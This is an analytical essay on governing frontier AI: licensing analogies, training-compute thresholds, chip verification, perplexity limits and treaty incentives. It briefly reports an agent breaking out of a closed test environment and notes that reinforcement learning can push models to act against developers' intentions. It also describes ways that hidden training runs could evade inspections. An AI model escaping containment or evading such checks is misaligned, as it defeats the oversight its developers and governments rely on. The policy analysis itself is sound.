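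In September 2025 the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel suggested that Trump's supporters were misrepresenting the man accused of murdering the activist Charlie Kirk. Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, called this incompatible with a broadcaster's duties and said, "we can do this the easy way or the hard way", as ITIF recounts. ABC took Kimmel off the air within hours and kept him off for almost a week. In March 2026 Carr warned stations over their coverage of the war with Iran, telling them to "correct course before their license renewals come up" (Jamison 2026, *The Government Shouldn't License Speech*).

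On 28 April, the day after Trump called for Kimmel's dismissal, the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for licence renewal within 30 days, although their renewals were not due until at least 2028. It had not used this procedure for decades, according to *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters* (2026). The order (FCC, 2026) gives an investigation into unlawful discrimination as the reason and does not mention Kimmel.

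Carr (2026) defended the decision in a letter to senators. He had asked for the discrimination investigation in March 2025, long before the dispute over Kimmel, and wrote that staff had found Disney, ABC's owner, evasive through several rounds of questions. The FCC had also called in another company's licences early. Carr accused the previous administration of abusing the same powers by leaving hundreds of licences belonging to the conservative broadcaster Sinclair unrenewed after pressure from Democrats. Even if true, this accusation would not show that the action against ABC was proper, but it would strengthen the case that both parties will use licences against their critics.

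Disney sued in August 2026, and on 25 November federal judge Loren AliKhan temporarily blocked the FCC's review of ABC's licences. The judge found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation for protected speech, and wrote that FCC Chairman Carr "has taken President Trump’s rhetoric as his marching orders" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). The FCC will appeal, according to Butts (2026), *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*.

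The court gave ABC a remedy seven months after the order, but ABC's stations could keep broadcasting during that time. An AI company waiting for permission could not sell its new model, and a rival might catch up within seven months. A regulator could therefore punish an AI company severely by delaying a licence, without ever refusing one.

### Private conversations and copied models

The scarcity that justified fairness duties for broadcasters has no close equivalent in AI. Chips are in short supply, but chatbots do not interfere with one another as stations on the same frequency do. Indecent broadcasts are limited partly because they reach people uninvited, which a chatbot's answers do not. They are also limited to protect children, and that reason does apply to AI, since eight in ten British children now use AI chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*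 (2026). Checking ages would protect them better than a watershed, because a chatbot can give different answers to a child and an adult at the same hour.

A complaints body would be much less useful for chatbots than for broadcasting. Thousands of people hear an offensive programme and any of them can complain, but only the user sees a chatbot's conversation, and that user may be a child who doesn't want to tell anyone.

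Regulators can test a model before release instead, as China does, but tests miss rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 conversations with distressed users. A test of 2,000 such conversations would show no dangerous answers about 82 per cent of the time (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). If the chatbot had 100,000 such conversations a week after release, it would give about ten dangerous answers a week. Inspectors could find more of them by reading users' chats, but that would reduce users' privacy. California and Oregon have chosen a milder option, annual reports by the companies.

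Open-weight models are the hardest to fit into a licensing system. Wheeler compares them to pirate radio. The FCC finds unlicensed stations by tracing their signals with direction-finding vehicles, and during Wheeler's time there it shut down one in a Brooklyn attic that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter. Inspectors can't find a model on a private computer this way because it sends out no signal to trace.

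Most people still use AI through a company's app or website, and a state can hold that company responsible whichever model it runs. Rules to protect children can therefore do a lot of good even if some users run their own models. But limits on dangerous abilities would have to take effect before anyone publishes a model's weights, because a few people with a copy could do most of the harm.

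## Limits on AI training and how they could be checked, 2023 to 2026

A limit that takes effect before anyone publishes a model has to apply to training. The ozone treaty limits CFCs by the tonne, and the chemical weapons treaty requires states to declare listed chemicals by the tonne. Most proposals for AI would instead measure training in arithmetic operations, because developers have generally needed more of them to train more capable models.

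### Thresholds in law

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a California law in force since January 2026 imposes safety duties on developers that train models above the same threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must normally assess and reduce serious risks. None of these rules prohibits training above its threshold.

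A training-compute threshold chosen in 2023 can miss the best models of 2026. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and often far less. These included models that had advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

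Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that compute thresholds rest largely on the assumption that companies improve AI through larger pretraining runs. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems or writing working code. They can also let a finished model reason for longer before it answers. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that these techniques yield different amounts of capability for the same compute, so two models with the same total FLOP can differ greatly in what they can do.

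### A draft ban on large training runs

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, have proposed something much stricter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a ban meant to last until people know how to build such systems safely, which might take decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would work as follows:

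- Members ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
- Governments locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and allow no large group of chips outside monitored sites. A large group means more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Inspectors check what the chips at monitored sites are doing, and can demand challenge inspections elsewhere.
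- Members restrict research that would make general AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify.

People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The United States and China would jointly run the agreement through an executive council. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept it, so they suggest starting with measures that build confidence and transparency. In October 2026 President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

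The draft's main limit is deliberately low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Two models released in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the agreement would have banned both training runs. It would therefore begin by forbidding what companies had already done, whereas the Montreal Protocol began with a freeze and moved to a 50 per cent cut over a decade.

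### The size of a forbidden run

Nvidia's B200 chip can perform about 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second in FP8, a low-precision number format that developers use for AI. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half that speed. In a day of 86,400 seconds, one chip then performs

0.5 × 4.5 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 1.94 × 10^20 operations

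Dividing 10^24 by this figure gives about 5,100 chip-days, or 51 chips running for 100 days. At an illustrative rental price of $8 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $1 million. The same calculation for the other thresholds shows how much they differ.

| Threshold | Where it applies | B200 chips needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | California's law | 5,100 for 100 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | 510 for 100 days |
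| 10^24 FLOP | Ban in the draft agreement | 51 for 100 days |
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring in the draft agreement | 1 for 51 days |

A lower limit on training runs leaves a wider margin of safety but is harder to check, because smaller runs are easier to hide. Nvidia sells a single cabinet that holds 72 chips of this generation. A run on 51 of them would draw roughly 90 kilowatts, including their servers, or about one part in 150,000 of the 13.8 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity that researchers could identify in 2024. That is too little to notice in satellite images or electricity demand. A run of 10^26 FLOP would draw about 9 megawatts for 100 days, which is much harder to hide.

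Inspectors would therefore need to know where the chips are, which is the purpose of the cap on unmonitored groups. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the same format. At half speed, 16 of them would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the cap is an obstacle to a banned run. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so inspectors could not rely on the cap to catch runs that only needed approval. Ten hidden groups of 16 could also share a banned run over the internet and finish it in two and a half months, plus any time lost to slow connections.

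A government could also break the agreement openly. With 100,000 B200 chips and no loss of efficiency, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 75 minutes and 10^26 in about five days. Other countries would struggle to agree on sanctions in that time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and say that a country might need a decade or more to do the same if members had scrapped their chips and chip factories. They decided against scrapping them so that people could keep using existing AI. The draft leaves room for members to go beyond sanctions and disrupt a forbidden project by whatever means they have.

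### What chips could report about themselves

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model) proposed a way to check that training runs stay within a limit. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep records of every training run. An inspector would collect fingerprints from some chips and ask the developer to show which run each one came from. The inspector could then repeat small parts of that run to confirm that the records were genuine and that the run was within the limit. Governments would also have to track chip sales, because inspectors could not check chips they didn't know about.

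Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of a company's chips. If a company secretly used 51 of its 10,000 chips for a banned run, a sample of 500 would have about a 93 per cent chance of including at least one of the 51. If it used 5,100 chips, a sample of ten would almost certainly be enough. A low limit therefore means more inspection as well as more searching, although 500 chips is still a manageable number.

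Another proposal is to verify where chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the message must travel there and back, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia was not in Canada, but not which building it was in. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. Because it was optional, smugglers could avoid the check by not installing it.

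Scher and colleagues judged in late 2025 that such remote checks were still at an early stage, and that if nobody knew where the chips were, owners could probably evade the checks, for example by refusing to update a chip's built-in software. Their proposed agreement therefore starts with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, and replaces some of those visits as members develop tamper-resistant devices.

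Inspectors must also distinguish training a new model from running an old one. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because a model spends much of that stage of training producing answers for developers to score, which uses chips in much the same way as answering customers' questions. An inspector might have to trace what happens to the answers, and would then see more of the company's work.

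Companies have begun to consider letting outsiders monitor their AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations at the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. They would monitor how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. This would give the public far more information than it has now. But the arrangement is voluntary, and the evaluators could not look for projects at other companies or in other countries.

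### Where the comparison with CFCs fails

AI chips resemble CFCs most closely at the production stage. Few companies made CFCs, and the supply of leading AI chips is even more concentrated because a single company makes the machines that print their circuits. Governments could plausibly count new chips at least as well as they counted new CFCs.

The chips already sold are a bigger problem. A spray-can factory needed fresh CFCs every week, so it had to change its product when the supply stopped, but a data centre can use the same chips for years. Scher and colleagues reject the argument that old chips will soon be a negligible share of the total, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. They also don't want to rely on owners to declare their chips, since the American and Chinese governments would each suspect the other of hiding some.

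A fixed limit on training compute also becomes less strict over time. A tonne of CFC-12 destroys as much ozone today as it did in 1987, but the compute needed to train a model of a given capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. If that continued, developers after three years could do with 10^24 FLOP what had once taken 27 times as much. To keep the ban as strict as it was at first, the members would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP by then, and to 10^22 after a little over four years. A single chip can perform 10^22 FLOP in less than two months. Eventually the limit would be low enough to cover home computers, which Scher and colleagues say governments might be unable to monitor and should not monitor anyway.

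Progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, as much as nearly two years of average progress would. A similar invention could undermine the agreement with little warning.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests having chips report their use to an international agency, which could lower the compute limit to compensate for better algorithms. The Montreal Protocol's members also tightened their limits repeatedly, but they did so to phase out CFCs sooner, whereas this agency would have to keep lowering its limit just to keep it equally strict.

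Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research itself. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance it, and propose interviews, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Doing so would also be very difficult, because a better algorithm may be a few pages of text that a researcher can keep secret or publish anonymously. The number of skilled people will also matter less as AI systems do more of the research, though those systems need chips that inspectors could monitor.

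Limits on training don't affect models that already exist. Old refrigerators kept leaking CFCs after the phase-out, but the amount left in them shrinks every year, whereas a model file does not wear out and anyone can copy it. Scher and colleagues therefore want a ban before anybody trains a dangerous model. Once one exists, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would take much more intrusive checks.

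Air samples exposed illegal production of CFC-11, but nothing similar exists for AI training. A training run releases no distinctive gas, and a data centre's heat looks the same whether its chips are training a model or running one for customers. The nearest equivalent may be testing models offered to the public. An unexpectedly capable model would suggest that its developer had broken the limit, but the developer might instead have found a better algorithm. Testing would also miss any model that a government kept secret.

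This makes inspections more important, but no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. The treaty can also give the accused state more than four days before inspectors enter. In that time a company could wheel a cabinet of 72 chips out of the building, and unlike chemical weapons, the chips would leave no chemical traces for inspectors to find.

### Inspections that reveal too much

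Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to limiting arms is inspection. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they show an enemy how to attack. If any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal too much to be safe, the two sides keep arming, even though both would prefer a limit.

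Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 5 if it is caught. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, a state gains on average by cheating as long as 10(1 − p) is greater than 5p, so p must exceed two-thirds to deter it. Now suppose the agreement is worth 4 to each of two states, but inspections thorough enough to deter cheating might also expose secrets worth 6 to each. If they did, both states would be better off without the agreement, although neither intended to cheat.

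Coe and Vaynman found this conflict in the rivalry of the great powers between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. The Iraqi government had reason to fear inspectors even when it had little left to hide, because American intelligence used the UN inspections to learn about Saddam Hussein's security forces. States can sometimes agree to inspections despite this conflict, as they did in the chemical weapons treaty, whose managed access rules let a state cover equipment and switch off computers. Inspectors at an AI data centre, however, would be there to examine the computers themselves.

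Someone who can read the weights on a chip can steal the model, and might learn what a military uses it for. Shavit's proposal therefore relies on fingerprints, which would let an inspector check a model without seeing it. A device that reported only whether a run was within the limit would help even more, provided both governments trusted it. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that such devices might determine whether an agreement is possible, not just make it easier to run.

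In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared modern weapons technologies on two features to find which make this conflict worst. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, because inspectors must look more closely when the two look alike. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, because inspections of a widely used technology expose more unrelated secrets. Agreements are hardest to reach when a technology is widely integrated and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

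Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart, because the same chips can train a model to design medicines or to plan attacks. They are also closely integrated, since banks, hospitals and armies may rent space in the same data centre. A limit on the total FLOP used in training avoids much of the first problem. It bans every large run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors only need to measure the run's size. This is simpler than the rule for chlorine, which counts as a weapon only if its owner means to use it as one. However, members also give up the civilian benefits of large models. The limit doesn't solve the problem of integration either, because inspectors would still enter buildings full of other people's data.

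### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring the trained model instead of the computation that went into it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is the company's chief scientist. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each word (or piece of a word) in a test, the model gives a probability p to the one that actually comes next. Over N words,

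loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gave the correct next words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss would be 1.39 and its perplexity 4. On average, it would be as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a perplexity that companies agreed not to go below.

A limit on perplexity partly solves the problem that algorithms keep improving. If a company finds a more efficient way to pretrain, its model's perplexity falls faster and reaches the limit sooner, whereas a limit on FLOP would let the company keep the whole gain. The Montreal Protocol weighted each tonne of a chemical by how much ozone it destroys, and limiting perplexity is an attempt to weight compute in a similar way.

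On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, included the measure in a broader proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI says shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind. In September it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent broke out of a closed test environment, and it says the pause carried "a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide for a penalty.

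Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, offered to work on shared measures, and listed three drawbacks of using loss alone. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 summarises them in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

The most serious problem is that perplexity does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. The table shows four OpenAI models that Kaplan compared, with their scores on an index of overall capability.

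| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similar to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Similar to GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly up to GPT-6.2.

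Kaplan also objects that a company could easily make its perplexity look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never produces the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable, but it would have infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to words that appear in the test. This limit would give companies a reason to do badly on the test, whereas they usually have a reason to exaggerate their scores.

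Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

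Ivanov estimated how much a perplexity limit might slow progress, using 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent (range 35 to 75) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If this holds for the leading companies, a cap could cut the pace of progress roughly in half at most.

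The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and effort into everything else. OpenAI also gained 22 points at similar loss in the roughly eleven months between GPT-4o and o3. Kaplan's scores appear to come from a version of the same index, and on that scale OpenAI's rate of improvement was about three times Ivanov's rate. That jump came from the introduction of reasoning models, so it may not be typical. As Ivanov points out, half the current pace would still give people more time to develop safeguards.

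Comparing different companies' models would be harder than tracking one company's. As Mowshowitz notes, developers split text into pieces differently and train on different data, and both affect the score. Ivanov could correct for the differences in splitting because he had the models on his own machine. For closed models, inspectors would need access to the version that exists after pretraining, which companies rarely release, and a stock of text that none of the companies had trained on. Inspectors could test only the models they knew about, so they would still have to look for chips that might be training a secret one.

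## What would make states and companies join, 2023 to 2026

Inspectors can enter a data centre only if the host government agrees. Companies are unlikely to limit their AI development unless the same rules bind their rivals. Many of the incentives in AI proposals since 2023 come from the ozone treaties, including a first agreement with few requirements, trade bans on non-members and help for poorer members.

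### A framework first and limits later

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue for a framework convention on AI. They worry that two rival treaties might emerge. The United States and its allies could agree on fairly light safety rules that preserved their lead, while China could gather countries that felt excluded and wanted a share of the benefits. A framework convention could include both groups because it would be vague enough to postpone the questions that divide them. It would also set up a regular conference where members could add rules as knowledge improved. A detailed treaty written in haste might lock in bad rules for decades, since treaties with many members are hard to amend.

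The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened one such convention for signature in September 2024. It exempts national defence and lets each country decide how to apply it to private companies, so it does little to restrain frontier developers.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) suggests a broader convention with nine possible protocols, on subjects from military AI to profit sharing. A protocol on public safety would be negotiated early and would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to the world.

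| Estimated risk | Who could develop the system |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone, unless national law forbids it |
| Manageable | Licensed developers that meet common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | Nobody, until better safeguards exist |

This scheme depends on estimating the risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can work towards that figure using records of how pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records for AI that might escape human control. Where scientists disagree, the proposal would use the most cautious reasonable estimate, which could put many commercial models in the two strictest groups.

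The main objection to a framework is that protocols take too long. Villalobos and Maas report how long it took, after earlier conventions entered into force, for the agreements that followed them to do the same.

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
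| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
| Ozone (Vienna) | Montreal Protocol | Under 4 months |

The ozone figure is misleadingly short, because the Vienna Convention took three and a half years to come into force. Just over five years passed between its adoption in 1985 and the London meeting that agreed to end CFC production. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a compute limit chosen at the start of five-year talks would be about 240 times looser by the end (3⁵ = 243).

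Villalobos and Maas accept much of this objection and propose a hybrid. States would accept detailed duties at once wherever they already agreed, and an international body would check compliance from the start. The convention would also list the protocols that members had to negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. But they cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework because they are deadlocked, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too. Villalobos and Maas see growing support for prohibiting some kinds of AI, but that seems optimistic after the Geneva talks of November 2026, where Russia would not accept the words "prohibitions and restrictions" even for autonomous weapons.

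### One problem at a time

*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) recommends separate agreements on particular problems. A narrower subject leaves governments less to bargain over, so they may find it easier to agree on something useful soon. The essay's example is armed conflict, especially autonomous weapons.

A narrow subject makes a rule easier to write, but a government that expects to lose from the rule still has no reason to accept it. States have negotiated some narrow agreements successfully, such as the one on blinding lasers. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi also affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement had no means of verification and did not require either government to give up anything it was known to want. Autonomous weapons are also a narrow subject, yet governments have discussed them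 since 2013 without agreeing on any new limit.

Some lawyers put more weight on the law that already exists. An article in Just Security, a website on law and security, notes that a few technologies, such as radio broadcasting, have their own international rules. But most international law is general enough to cover new inventions. For example, the International Court of Justice has held that the ban on the use of force applies whatever the weapon. Such general rules can help judge what a state does with AI, but they don't limit the size of a training run. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI are needed, given technology leaders' own warnings about it. Those warnings may help persuade governments, but they don't oblige any state to accept a limit.

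Britain has proposed starting with principles. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement by the UK Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

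The G20 includes the United States and China, the two countries whose participation matters most. It also includes Russia, which could block a declaration because the G20 normally adopts them by consensus. G20 leaders already promised in 2023 to ensure that AI serves the good of all humanity, but that promise changed little. Disclosure and independent checks would add more if governments specified what companies must disclose and to whom. The Vienna Convention also began with little more than shared research and data.

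### How a limit would end

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could give up CFCs for good because they found other ways to cool food and clean circuit boards. A limit on AI training would mean giving up benefits that might grow every year, so governments would want to know when the limit would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed earlier agreements on arms and the environment and found none with a test for deciding that its purpose was achieved and the whole treaty could lapse. The provisions in these agreements mainly cover how a dissatisfied state can leave.

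| Treaty | Terms for ending or leaving it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | After about 14 years, any member could end it with two years' notice | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | No end date, but a state could leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests | The United States left in 2002 |
| START, a nuclear arms treaty, 1991 | It lasted 15 years and could be extended | Later treaties replaced it, and the last expired in 2026 |
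| Paris Agreement, 2015 | A state can give a year's notice once three years have passed | The United States left, rejoined and left again |

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO, the Western military alliance, have agreed to cap training compute, while some less advanced states remain outside. The cap would work as follows:

- It lasts five years.
- During that time a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing it. They must address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society.
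- If the members cannot agree on the conditions, they can extend the cap by two years or let it end.
- A member can leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

Finke would impose the limit immediately and decide later how to lift it, which reverses the order used for ozone. Imposing the limit first answers much of the objection about speed but makes the first agreement far harder to sign.

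The plan also has a weakness at the five-year mark, because any member that wants the cap to end can refuse an extension if it needs everyone's consent. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons faced the same problem in November 2026, when their talks were about to lapse, and gave up most of what they wanted. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead. Companies would also prepare for the end date, perhaps by building data centres and planning training runs for the day after.

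A treaty could relax its limit when a safety condition is met instead of on a fixed date, but it is hard to write a condition that nobody can satisfy by accident or by cheating. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. In a later challenge open to anyone, several people managed it within five days. A treaty that relied on the earlier result would have relaxed its limit too soon.

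Counting accidents would not be much better. Finke cites a database with 370 AI incidents for 2025, while the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) uses another that recorded more than 7,900 in 2024. The counts differ about twentyfold, probably because the databases define and collect incidents differently. The choice of database could therefore determine whether a limit ended. A low count would also be weak evidence about models more powerful than those in use.

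The four months' notice for withdrawal is based on the time needed to build a data centre. Finke imagines that a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a large training run and starts building a data centre. The fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so members would need to be free to respond within that time. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less. The short notice protects a member from outsiders, but it also gives the other members little time to react if the United States or China leaves. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider could develop frontier AI.

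### Export controls and trade bans

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers partly got around this by renting chips abroad. Since 19 November 2026 an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

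If that estimate is right, the controls can slow a competitor considerably. But they differ from the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, which a country could escape by joining the treaty or keeping to its limits. The United States has not offered to restore China's access to American chips in exchange for a limit on AI training, so the controls give the Chinese government a reason to build its own chip industry but no reason to restrain its AI developers.

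The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, says export controls make countries less willing and less able to cooperate on AI safety. A Chinese researcher and a Cambridge researcher jointly led its report, which favours a system centred on the United Nations. China has an obvious interest in weaker controls, but the argument about willingness is plausible. The organisation also says the controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI, which is hard to reconcile with Moonshot's reported fears.

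*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about superintelligence, comes closer to the ozone model. Only members could own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so a state that wanted such chips would have to join and accept inspections. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

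Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe a similar plan by Trager and colleagues. An international body would certify states that met its safety standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit sharing the two most promising incentives. They cite Hoffman and colleagues' finding that treaties on trade and finance worked best, but that does not show that trade penalties would work in treaties on other subjects.

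Trade bans also work only if an outsider loses more from them than it would by joining. In the ten-country example based on Barrett's model, a country lost 2 by cutting its own CFCs, and an outsider lost 0.5 from each member's trade ban. Suppose the loss from joining rises to 5. Even if the other nine countries are members, the last one loses only 4.5 from their bans, so it stays out. Yet if all ten joined, each would still gain 10 − 6 = 4. High profits from AI could similarly make the loss from joining larger than the loss from trade bans.

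A ban on chip sales would put the most pressure on countries that want advanced AI but cannot make the chips. The United States designs the leading chips and China is building its own supply, so neither is easy to exclude. Those two governments could use trade measures to help bring other countries into an agreement, but they would first have to agree with each other.

### What members would get in return

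The Multilateral Fund paid developing countries for the extra cost of giving up CFCs. Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so a limit on training would do them little direct harm. But they would lose the chance to use better models later, and nobody can calculate that loss as they could the price of new equipment for a refrigerator factory.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues therefore propose sharing the benefits. Members could get access to safe AI systems, and governments could jointly pay for AI work on vaccines or clean energy. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons can similarly get help with nuclear power. Villalobos and Maas would also reserve some benefits for states that keep the rules.

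Access to AI may be a weaker reward than access to nuclear technology was. Anyone can already download Chinese models that are only some months behind the best American ones, and a treaty could not undo their release. For many countries, the lack of infrastructure is the greater obstacle. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite figures showing that 37 per cent of people in Africa used the internet, compared with up to 91 per cent in Europe. Money for electricity, networks and data centres might attract more governments than access to AI models, though the data centres would also need inspecting.

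Cass-Beggs and colleagues think companies and governments will be more willing to promise to share profits before they have earned them. They mention a proposed "windfall clause", under which an AI company would give away profits above a very high level, such as 1 per cent of the world's economic output. That is now more than $1 trillion a year, so no company would owe anything yet. The promise is therefore easy to make, but it would not fund benefits, such as a power station, for a government deciding whether to join. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that it remains uncertain how to persuade states to join institutions that constrain them.

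### Larger profits and no substitute

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), the lead author of the draft ban on large training runs, compares the CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion to argue that limits on AI would meet much stronger commercial opposition. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a market's size normally means a year's sales, while a company's stock market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years.

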